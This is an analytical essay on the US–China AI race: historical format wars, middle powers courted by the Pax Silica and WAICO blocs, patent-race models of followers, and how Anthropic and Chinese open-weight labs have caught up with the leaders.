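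### Format wars without an outside winner

Often one of the racers wins. Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and JVC launched the incompatible VHS the following year. Sony had a strong early lead, but VHS took over the market, which the Office of Technology Assessment credited to the marketing power of Matsushita, JVC's parent company. Physics Today (1991) reported a common view that Sony blamed its defeat on a shortage of films available on Betamax and bought Columbia Pictures partly to avoid the same problem with HDTV.

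Outsiders did badly in the contest between Betamax and VHS. Zenith agreed in 1977 to sell Betamax machines under its own name, but Betamax lost. RCA sold VHS recorders made by Matsushita and also tried a different technology, a videodisc player that could not record. It launched the player in 1981 and gave up three years later, after losing more than $500 million. If the videodisc had succeeded, it would now be a standard example of an outsider beating two distracted rivals.

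Sometimes both rivals lose to something else. Around 2000, Sony and Philips promoted the Super Audio CD as the successor to the compact disc, while a group that included Toshiba and Matsushita promoted DVD-Audio. Both formats offered better sound than the CD, but most listeners preferred the convenience of MP3 files, even though these sounded worse than CDs. Apple, a computer company, built a large business on downloads with the iPod and the iTunes Store.

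The two camps were competing over a quality that most customers cared little about, which is the mistake the mechanism predicts. But their quarrel probably did little for Apple. People were already sharing enormous numbers of MP3 files by 1999, before most had heard of either disc. A single agreed format would probably have lost as well, so this case barely passes the counterfactual test.

### Do the leaders in AI share one approach?

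The leading American and Chinese AI developers largely share the same approach. They train very large neural networks, mostly transformers, to predict text and other data, and then improve them by rewarding successful answers. They differ over how much to publish, which chips to use and how cheaply to run their models, but these differences are smaller than the one between analogue and digital television. If the shared approach stopped improving while a different one continued to improve, both countries would be vulnerable to being overtaken at the same time.

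A few well-funded companies are looking for alternatives. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that predicting words is a poor route to human-level intelligence. His Paris company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised about $1 billion in 2026 to build systems that learn how the world behaves by predicting its abstract features. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $2 billion in 2025 and has disclosed little about its methods.

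Together, these two sums are less than 3 per cent of American private investment in AI in 2024. The companies could still win, since the winning side in HDTV also spent the least. But General Instrument could demonstrate its idea with a prototype, whereas a new approach to AI might need as much compute as the current one before anyone could tell whether it was better. In that case, its inventors would have to raise far more money or turn to the leaders for help. The current approach is also still improving quickly, which makes it harder to overtake.

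The leaders are less committed to one method than NHK was. Google DeepMind, for instance, also works on models that simulate environments and on models that produce text by refining a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time. Much of what the leaders have bought would also be useful under another approach. The chips in a MUSE receiver could only decode MUSE, whereas the processors in an AI data centre can train many kinds of neural network, and the buildings and power supplies don't depend on the method. In the arithmetic above, this is like having spent most of the 50 on things the new approach also needs, which brings the racer's threshold for switching close to the newcomer's.

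So the leaders could probably copy a breakthrough within months if they found out how it worked. General Instrument's American competitors did so in 1990, and DeepSeek did so with OpenAI's first reasoning model. An outsider in AI would also lack the protection of an official standard. Once the FCC had chosen a digital system, every station and television maker had to use it, but no regulator will require the world to use one company's AI model.

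An outsider's lead could last longer if its method was hard to infer from the finished product, or if the method ran badly on the hardware the leaders own. The second depends partly on which chips the leaders buy. General-purpose AI processors let them switch methods, but more specialised chips are cheaper to run. In 2024 the American start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers. If the leaders filled their data centres with chips like that, they would be in much the same position as NHK.

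## What states outside the race gain when both sides court them

Few countries have a company like General Instrument to back, but many have minerals, cheap electricity, a useful location or a vote in international bodies. Each rival may pay for these partly to keep them from the other. Simmel described how a third party can profit from this kind of bidding without being strong.

### What sets the price

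Suppose a country's support is worth 14 to one rival and 8 to the other, and giving it costs the country 2. If both bid, the second rival drops out at 8, so the first must pay slightly more than that. If only the first were interested, it could offer slightly more than 2. The rivalry is therefore worth about 6 to the country. If the support became worth 30 to the first rival, the price would still be about 8, because the second rival would still drop out at that point.

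A country therefore does best when the side it turns down also wants it badly and could plausibly have won it. A close ally gains less from bidding because everyone knows it won't defect. Competition among outsiders also lowers the price. If three similar countries offer data centre sites and each rival needs only one, the country left over will undercut the others until the price is back near 2.

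Good relations with both sides can also save a country money on defence. Hunter (1980) modelled three cases in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*. If one country has secret treaties with each of the others, it starts to disarm at once, while the other two race until the weaker one catches up and then disarm as well. If two countries ally against the third, forces grow until the weaker side approaches parity, and then both sides cut back. If every country fears an alliance of the other two, all three arm without limit.

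In a simple example, three countries each have forces of 100, and each tries to match the combined forces of its potential opponents. Without treaties, each faces 200, so all three double their forces, and then each faces 400. If one country has treaties with both of the others, it has no opposing forces to match, and its two partners only have to match each other.

The country with the treaties falls behind in weapons while the others race, so its gain is the money it saves. The result also depends on secrecy. If the rivals discovered both treaties, each might fear that the third country would join the other side, and all three would have reason to arm again. Hunter concludes that two-way arms races would escalate without end only if the racers feared such alliances. A bystander that both sides court may therefore be one reason they keep racing.

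### American technology for China

China is the most important example of a country that gained from being courted. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, and President Nixon saw a chance to use China to balance the Soviet Union. In 1971 he ended a trade embargo dating from the Korean War, and he visited Beijing the next year.

Little technology followed at first. The United States raised no serious objection when Britain licensed a Rolls-Royce jet engine to China in 1975, and President Ford approved the sale of two advanced computers in 1976. Much more came after the United States and China opened full diplomatic relations and signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States offered China military equipment other than weapons. It also gave Chinese goods the low tariffs it refused to Soviet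 goods. China let the Americans monitor Soviet missile tests from listening posts in Xinjiang, which replaced stations they had lost in the Iranian revolution.

In 1982 China announced that it would keep its distance from both superpowers and resumed talks with Moscow. The following year the Reagan administration moved China into the same export-control group as many friendly countries. The bidding mechanism predicts this change, although American exporters had also lobbied for it. By the late 1980s the United States was selling China torpedoes and radars and had begun a $550 million project to fit Chinese fighter jets with American electronics. About 30,000 Chinese students were at American universities.

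The United States suspended arms sales after the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989, and the fighter project soon collapsed. But China kept its low tariffs and the knowledge its students and engineers had gained.

American courtship probably explains much about when China's rise began but little about how far it went. China started to break up its collective farms and allow small rural firms in the late 1970s, and these reforms raised output without American technology. Foreign investment rose from about $3.4 billion in 1989 to more than $27 billion in 1993. Most of that increase came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Washington no longer needed China as a counterweight, and much of the money came from or through Hong Kong and Taiwan. Most of China's rise in the world economy also came after 1992.

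Without the Soviet threat, the United States might have kept its embargo on China longer, which would have delayed China's access to Western markets. But the embargo was itself a product of the Cold War, so some of what China gained was relief from a restriction the rivalry had created. Its gain therefore looks smaller compared with a world without the Cold War.

Other countries' records suggest that being courted by both sides is neither necessary nor sufficient for rapid growth. India got steel plants from the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany, and a great deal of American food aid, but its economy grew slowly until the 1980s. South Korea and Taiwan stayed firmly on the American side and grew much faster. The clearest example of bidding is Egypt, where the Soviet Union helped pay for the Aswan High Dam after the United States withdrew its own offer in 1956, partly because Egypt had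 bought arms from the Soviet bloc.

China did overtake one of the two racers and is now the other's main rival. But it had about a fifth of the world's people and a government intent on industrial growth. Of the states that both sides are courting over AI, only India has a comparable population.

### Two AI blocs

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founders: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kazakhstan had joined by June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and the European Commission signed for the EU that month. By August the group had 25 signatories. Thirty-five countries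 also signed a separate AI statement that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains few firm commitments and guarantees nobody any chips. Its signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and intend to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology and resisting unfair trade. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). In November ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco that sets up five working groups and commits them to coordinate against economic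 coercion (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among them, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and others. At least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). WAICO is a formal intergovernmental body, whereas Pax Silica rests on a declaration. Members mainly hope for a say in AI rules and technical standards, and China can also offer them cheap open-weight models.

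Kyle Chan of Brookings explains why Washington and Beijing differ in tone in Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026). Washington already has a network of powerful allies, while Beijing has to win over third countries to build a coalition, and this gives what he calls "swing countries" some power.

The United States has started to object to countries that join both sides' initiatives. Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter requiring Pax Silica members to commit exclusively to the American side, but had not decided whether to send it (The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan's AI Balancing Could Challenge Old Logic of Geopolitical Rivalry*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026), the draft was addressed to all 35 countries that had signed either Pax Silica or the statement on AI. In October the department said publicly that countries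 could not be trusted partners while taking a substantial part in rival initiatives. China's Science and Technology Daily called the American group "an exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

An ultimatum is tempting for the side with the better offer. Suppose a country gets benefits worth 6 from one side and 4 from the other. If the first side demands exclusivity, the country stays with it and loses the 4, unless the second side raises its offer above 6. The first side can therefore take away 40% of the country's gains without offering anything more. But it risks starting a new round of bidding, which may be one reason the letter was still a draft.

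Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, anticipated much of this in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025). He argued that outsiders could balance between the two powers if both mainly wanted to sell AI, but would have to pick a patron if both treated it as a weapon. He thought the hardest case was a mixture, much like the blocs of 2026, in which the United States guards its best models and China, lagging behind, spreads its own cheaply.

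### Kazakhstan and the Emirates

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. As of October, it was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026). Kazakhstan has about 21 million people, important minerals and cheap electricity, and it wants to depend less on oil.

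Kazakhstan's largest AI project is a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. In June the government and the state-linked telecoms company signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia. The plan is to invest $10 billion and install 100,000 AI processors. Construction has begun, and the AI minister hopes to have 186 megawatts of capacity running in 2027. The American company xAI had about twice as many processors at a single site in 2025. Chips and servers usually account for most of the cost of an AI data centre, so much of the $10 billion would go to foreign suppliers.

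Local officials say Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, though this figure covers all industries. Kazakhstan has so far benefited from both sides, but Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that the country was in a "very precarious spot".

The UAE made a different bargain. Its leading AI company, G42, once had close ties with Chinese firms such as Huawei. Under American pressure, it agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than 25 times what Kazakhstan plans for 2027. The first gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI and Oracle. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its spending in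 the country would reach $15.2 billion by the end of 2029.

In return, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years and to finance American data centres at least as powerful as those on its own soil. These investments may pay well, and such pledges often include spending that was already likely. Even so, much more money is supposed to flow from the UAE to the United States than the other way, which is not what one would expect of a country that others are bidding for. The UAE mainly gained permission to buy advanced chips. According to early reports, it could import up to 500,000 from Nvidia a year, four-fifths of them for American companies. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved a much smaller amount for G42, equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors.

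| | Kazakhstan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Main project | 100,000 processors at Ekibastuz, $10 billion planned | 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi |
| What it controls | Land, electricity, minerals, domestic law | Land, electricity, domestic law, large investment funds, G42 |
| What it depends on others for | Nvidia chips, American export licences, the models beneath its Kazakh-language ones | Nvidia chips, American export licences, OpenAI's and Microsoft's technology |
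| Ties with China | WAICO member, growing Chinese investment | G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers and holdings; not a WAICO member |

The United States keeps a lot of power through its export licences. Kazakhstan's first national supercomputer was late because the country had to wait for a licence. The two main Kazakh-language models are built on models that Meta released, though nobody can recall Meta's models once people have downloaded them.

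The licences also complicate the claim that these countries gain from the race. Since October 2023 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in Kazakhstan and the Gulf, largely to keep the chips from reaching China. When Washington does these countries a favour, it is partly removing an obstacle that the rivalry created, as it was with China in the 1970s. Cheap power and Emirati money would probably have attracted data centres without the race, so the gain due to the race is smaller than the headline sums.

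The UAE could use its Chinese connections to bargain only while it had them. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes the UAE as aligning with the United States from a position of strength, using its capital, energy and location to win concessions. But it also warns that junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if their patron's priorities change.

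### Why the race may push outsiders aside

Events in June 2026 support a gloomier view. Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing a new model publicly. It later lifted both restrictions, but in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues (2026) see the episode as a reminder that much of the world depends on the whims of the US government for access to the best AI.

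In the 1950s the Soviet Union gave China one of the largest transfers of technology in history, and in 1960 it recalled some 1,400 experts within weeks, leaving many projects unfinished. China could still run the factories that were already complete, but a country that uses a foreign AI model over the internet would have nothing to run if the supplier cut off access. Data centres on its own soil are safer because it could in theory seize the machines, but it would then get no new chips, and the old ones would be obsolete within a few years.

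Other critics worry more about a gradual loss of control than about sudden cut-offs. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes how the United States presses its allies to adopt its controls and standards, and how access to chips and data centres has become a means of coercion. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Cyberattacks and job losses can still affect countries that had no part in the race.

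Hosting can also harm the people who live nearby, even when their government gains from being courted. The Philippines, another Pax Silica member, has agreed to a manufacturing and data hub at New Clark City, on land the size of about 3,000 football fields. The hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, according to government estimates. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations have united to oppose it, and that opponents fear it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

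If AI progress is very fast, the superpowers may not court other states for long. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that the best AI will also produce the fastest improvements in AI, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Middle powers would then depend on a superpower winning without a devastating war, keeping control of its AI systems and respecting other states' sovereignty afterwards. Forethought, a research group, starts from a similar scenario but argues that allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea have some leverage because the United States needs them to beat China. It recommends that they help the United States and insist on lasting access to the technology in return, but concedes that it is hard to see what Britain could do if the United States later broke its word.

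That bargain weakens once one side wins, because the winner no longer needs help. Simmel's third party loses its position when the two rivals unite or when one of them wins. Outsiders should therefore prefer benefits they can keep, such as trained people, factories and downloaded models, to promises of future access.

### How middle powers might respond

Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that the best strategy depends on the rate of AI progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four possible worlds.

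In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, the American lead over China grows, and Washington restricts access to the best models. Countries that have something essential to the supply chain have the best chance of keeping their access. The other three worlds are Tiered Access, where the gap is large but progress is slower; Transform or Die, where progress is fast but cheap models stay close behind; and Adopt for Advantage, where progress is slower and the gap is small.

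The gap between the two sides' models matters most for bargaining. When it is small, a country that one side refuses can get a similar model from the other or download one for free. Both sides then have to compete for its business, though it gains less from winning their favour. When the gap is large, access to the best models is worth far more, but a country that needs it can get it only from the leader, so its bargaining position is at its weakest.

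Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend seeking leverage at a chokepoint because it is useful in almost every scenario. They add that the best moves have to come early, as when Taiwan invested in semiconductors long before anyone knew how valuable they would become. But most countries have no obvious chokepoint to pursue, and those that guess wrong may spend heavily on something buyers can get elsewhere.

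Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that they can preserve some choice by acting together. Countries that negotiate as a group also can't undercut one another. Chatham House suggests that middle powers could buy computing power together, adopt common technical rules and run joint research programmes. It cites the EU as the most developed example but does not expect the EU to lead at the frontier.

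A united front is hard to hold because each member can do better by accepting a private offer. The UAE and Kazakhstan each negotiated their own terms. Members' interests also differ, since a country that makes chip machinery worries about export markets and one that buys AI services worries about price.

A more ambitious group could build its own frontier models. Leicht estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, slightly more than all American private investment in AI in 2024. Rich countries could afford it together, but they would have to start before they knew whether they would lose access, and they would still need Nvidia's chips or a substitute.

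In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend a different contest, in which middle powers compete to adopt frontier AI in their governments and economies. Middle powers have working institutions and industries for AI to transform, and they don't have to spend money building the models. Jeffrey Ding's theory supports the idea, since it holds that great powers rise by spreading new technologies throughout their economies.

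Adopting imported models would probably do more for most people's incomes than building a national one. But adoption doesn't secure access to those models, and Leicht and Ball ask what arrangements could durably guarantee it. The more a country's hospitals, tax offices and factories depend on imported models, the more damage a cut-off would do. To protect itself, the country would need a bottleneck of its own, or open models good enough to fall back on.

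### What a decisive role would require

States gain most from the rivalry when they could plausibly turn to either side and have something scarce to offer. Kazakhstan is in this position, as the UAE was before it aligned with the United States. India also has the leverage of a huge market. Some close allies do well for other reasons. South Korea, for example, benefits from its memory-chip makers' profits. Many countries that have joined a bloc have so far received little beyond membership.

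None of these states looks likely to overtake the United States or China in AI. Chatham House judges that no middle power can feasibly compete with their scale and spending. A country might come to use AI better than they do, or to have a higher income per head, and still have no power over either of them.

To become decisive, a state would have to keep its position even if the United States and China turned against it together:

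- **Compute.** It would need chips that neither rival could block, along with the machines and materials to make more of them. The UAE's campus runs on American-designed chips, so more data centres of that kind would make the Emirates richer but no more independent.
- **Energy.** Large supplies of power attract data centres, but too many countries have them for any one to hold the racers back. Either rival could also build more power stations at home.
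- **Talent.** It would need to keep its researchers and its companies. Britain had DeepMind until 2014, when Google bought it for more than $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now counts as a major strategic loss.
- **A chokepoint.** A supplier such as ASML or TSMC could delay both rivals, but this would not give its country a frontier model.

A coalition would have more power over both racers than any single state. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea used their hold over chip production together, they could slow both racers for years, perhaps to press for a halt to AI development. However, three of the four have signed the Pax Silica declaration, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence against China. These ties leave the countries with the strongest hold over the supply chain among the least free to use it against both sides.

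## Whether a smaller AI lab can overtake the leaders

No state other than the United States and China is near the AI frontier, but some small companies have reached it or come within a few months of it. Anthropic started in 2021 as a much smaller lab than OpenAI or Google, and by late 2026 its models topped several rankings. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, came close to the best American models in 2024 and 2025 with far less money. Both companies were outsiders in the contest between OpenAI and Google, though not in the one between the United States and China.

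### What a follower gets from the leaders

Research is expensive because most ideas fail. Suppose a leader tries ten ideas at $10 million each and one works. A follower that learns which idea worked can spend $10 million instead of $100 million. It may learn this from a published paper, as OpenAI did with the transformer, or from a product that shows an approach works, as DeepSeek did with o1.

Staff who move between labs also take their knowledge with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3, so they already knew how to train a large language model.

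A follower can also learn directly from a leader's model through distillation, which means sending that model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, but the follower's model mostly learns what the leader's model can already do. The leading labs forbid distillation of their models and try to detect it.

The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls quickly as chips and methods improve. According to a 2025 finding on the *Open-weight models* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

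Finally, a company that fears one leader may fund a rival to it. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, and from 2023 Google and Amazon invested billions in Anthropic. Google was funding a competitor of its own AI lab, much as one of the two rivals in Simmel's account helps a third party in order to hurt the other.

A single dominant lab would also lose staff and show others what works, so only the funding clearly depends on rivalry. Rivalry can spread the leaders' knowledge faster, because they release products sooner, but it also gives them a reason to stop publishing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing competition as one reason.

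### When a follower should give up

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues worked out when a firm that is behind should keep going. In their basic model, two firms race for a patent, and only the first to make the discovery gets anything. The longer a firm has worked on the problem, the better its chances. One firm alone could expect a profit, but if both carry on to the end, both can expect a loss.

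If the follower can never overtake the leader in experience, even a tiny head start will drive the follower out of the race. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever the other firm does. The follower would still expect to lose money by continuing at that point, so it would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

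When research comes in stages, a follower can hope to overtake the leader. It may get lucky with the first discovery and jump ahead, and the old leader may then be the one to quit. A follower can also have this hope if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because it can speed up before the leader reacts.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, and in each round a firm can take one step at a cost of 8, sprint two steps at a cost of 20, or quit. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the leader takes a single step and the follower sprints, they finish together and each has an even chance of the prize. If both sprint, the leader wins. Neither can afford to be predictable, so each chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent. If p is the chance that the leader takes a single step and q is the chance that the follower quits,

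50p − 20 = 0, so p = 0.4

92q + 42(1 − q) = 80, so q = 0.76

The first line sets the follower's expected gain from sprinting equal to the zero it gets by quitting. The second sets the leader's expected gain from a single step equal to the 80 that a sprint guarantees. The follower therefore sprints 24 per cent of the time, draws level in 40 per cent of those attempts and wins half the ties, so its chance of winning is just under 5 per cent.

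A follower two or more steps behind should always quit, because it would still be behind even if it sprinted. A bigger prize makes level firms compete hard for longer, but a follower two steps behind still quits. If the information delay shrinks towards zero, even a follower one step behind quits.

Some AI start-ups gave up in roughly this way. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI, which then stopped building its own large models. But many other followers carried on, including some that were far behind.

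The model leaves out two things that probably explain why. First, an AI race has more than one prize, since a company can earn money from the second-best system, especially if it is cheaper. Second, an AI follower can copy much of what the leader has done, whereas the firms in the model learn nothing from each other. But copying brings a follower only to where the leader was some time ago. To overtake the leader, it needs a discovery of its own, better use of what everyone knows, or a leader that slows down.

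### How Anthropic drew level

When Anthropic caught up depends on the measure. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks Anthropic reported and soon led a popular ranking based on users' votes. OpenAI moved ahead again that September with o1. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. They work for or with Anthropic, but the company did have a clear lead in this area.

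Anthropic was tied for first overall in independent rankings by October 2026 at the latest. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in that October's *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

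Anthropic's revenue rose even faster than its rankings. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, the smaller company's revenue almost triples each year relative to its rival's, so it could overtake a company five times its size in about a year and a half.

There is little sign that OpenAI and Google damaged each other, so neither the truel nor a war of attrition explains Anthropic's rise. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction, and Google had little to do with that.

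The best evidence that the rivalry between OpenAI and Google helped Anthropic is the investment Anthropic received. By early 2025 Amazon had committed $8 billion to it and Google about $3 billion, and both supplied it with chips. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion between them, although Microsoft was OpenAI's most important backer. A young company could hardly have trained frontier models without this much support. The investors had other motives too, since Anthropic spends a great deal on their chips and cloud services. Much of the competition that helped Anthropic was between cloud companies, and the rivalry between OpenAI and Google's AI lab was only part of it.

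Other small labs had access to the same investors. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, mostly from Microsoft, Nvidia and a few wealthy individuals, but within a year it was no longer a serious competitor. All of these labs were raising money during the same rivalry, so the rivalry can't explain why Anthropic succeeded where Inflection failed. Anthropic had a team with unusual experience and concentrated early on programming and business customers, who pay well. The race probably made it possible for a third lab to reach the top, but Anthropic's own choices do more to explain why it was the lab that did.

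Anthropic was also no longer small by the time it caught up with the leaders. It met the test for overtaking at least one of them, but it did so by becoming a third racer with the same kind of chips, funding and staff as the other two.

### DeepSeek and the open-weight developers

Most of the labs that have come close without such resources are Chinese, and most of them release their models' weights. Open models used to lag far behind. On a combined score from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 2 got 40 points and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 came within about 1.5 points of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and an analysis listed by Epoch AI describes it as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

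DeepSeek has relied less on outside investors than Anthropic has. The hedge fund that backs it paid for its early work and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the American export controls of October 2022. The race between the United States and China probably hurt DeepSeek at first by making chips harder to get, although the shortage also gave it a strong reason to use them efficiently.

Commentators disagree about how much Chinese labs owe to distillation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), describes how accusations of distillation grew louder in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and Chinese labs then went more than two months without releasing a model that attracted much attention. Critics took this as proof that the labs had depended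 on copying. In late October Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large improvement that 佘 sees as a direct counterexample.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is decent evidence that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, doesn't fully explain Moonshot's progress. The model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot says it used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, across hundreds of kinds of task. This requires computing power and good tasks but no teacher model. However, one release can't show how much the base model had already learned from American models.

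### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the same level. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was then 177 days behind. The lag at launch was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it has not shrunk steadily towards zero.

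The measured lag also depends on the starting date. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot offered the model through its own online service on 23 October. Counting from that day, it was only 52 days behind. On another Artificial Analysis index it scored 55 at the time, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. An open model can therefore come close to the top and fall well behind within six weeks.

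Such swings make forecasts unreliable. In *Prediction*, Dborin looked at a similar chart and predicted that a frontier open model would appear on 3 December 2026. Raschka calculated a gap of three months for that same day.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the same backward-looking method to a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. In October, the best open model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Cybersecurity scores can understate a developer's general ability. Moonshot, for example,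 deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at writing attack code before releasing the weights.

Public tests may make open models seem closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on seventeen benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Open models lagged by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can train for tests whose questions they know, and questions sometimes end up in the training data by accident. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that closed models also tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores, according to a summary of his views by 4o4-ai.

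| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag of the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |

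All these figures leave out models that the leading labs have built but not released. The true gap is

measured lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, and Moonshot held its own back for one month, the true gap would be about five months instead of three. Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's progress looks faster once the data include its internal models, so its lead seems to be larger than the public record shows.

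Hidden progress also affects the decision to stay in the race. In the patent model, a follower one step behind may keep competing, while a follower two steps behind should quit. A lab that judges its position by released models may think it is one step behind when it is two.

### Why the leads might widen

The leaders have far more computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Lambert was surprised that such an advantage had not already widened the gap. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests closed labs may pull ahead by training on feedback from their users. He thinks the long-run outcome depends mostly on money, because revenue pays for the next round of investment.

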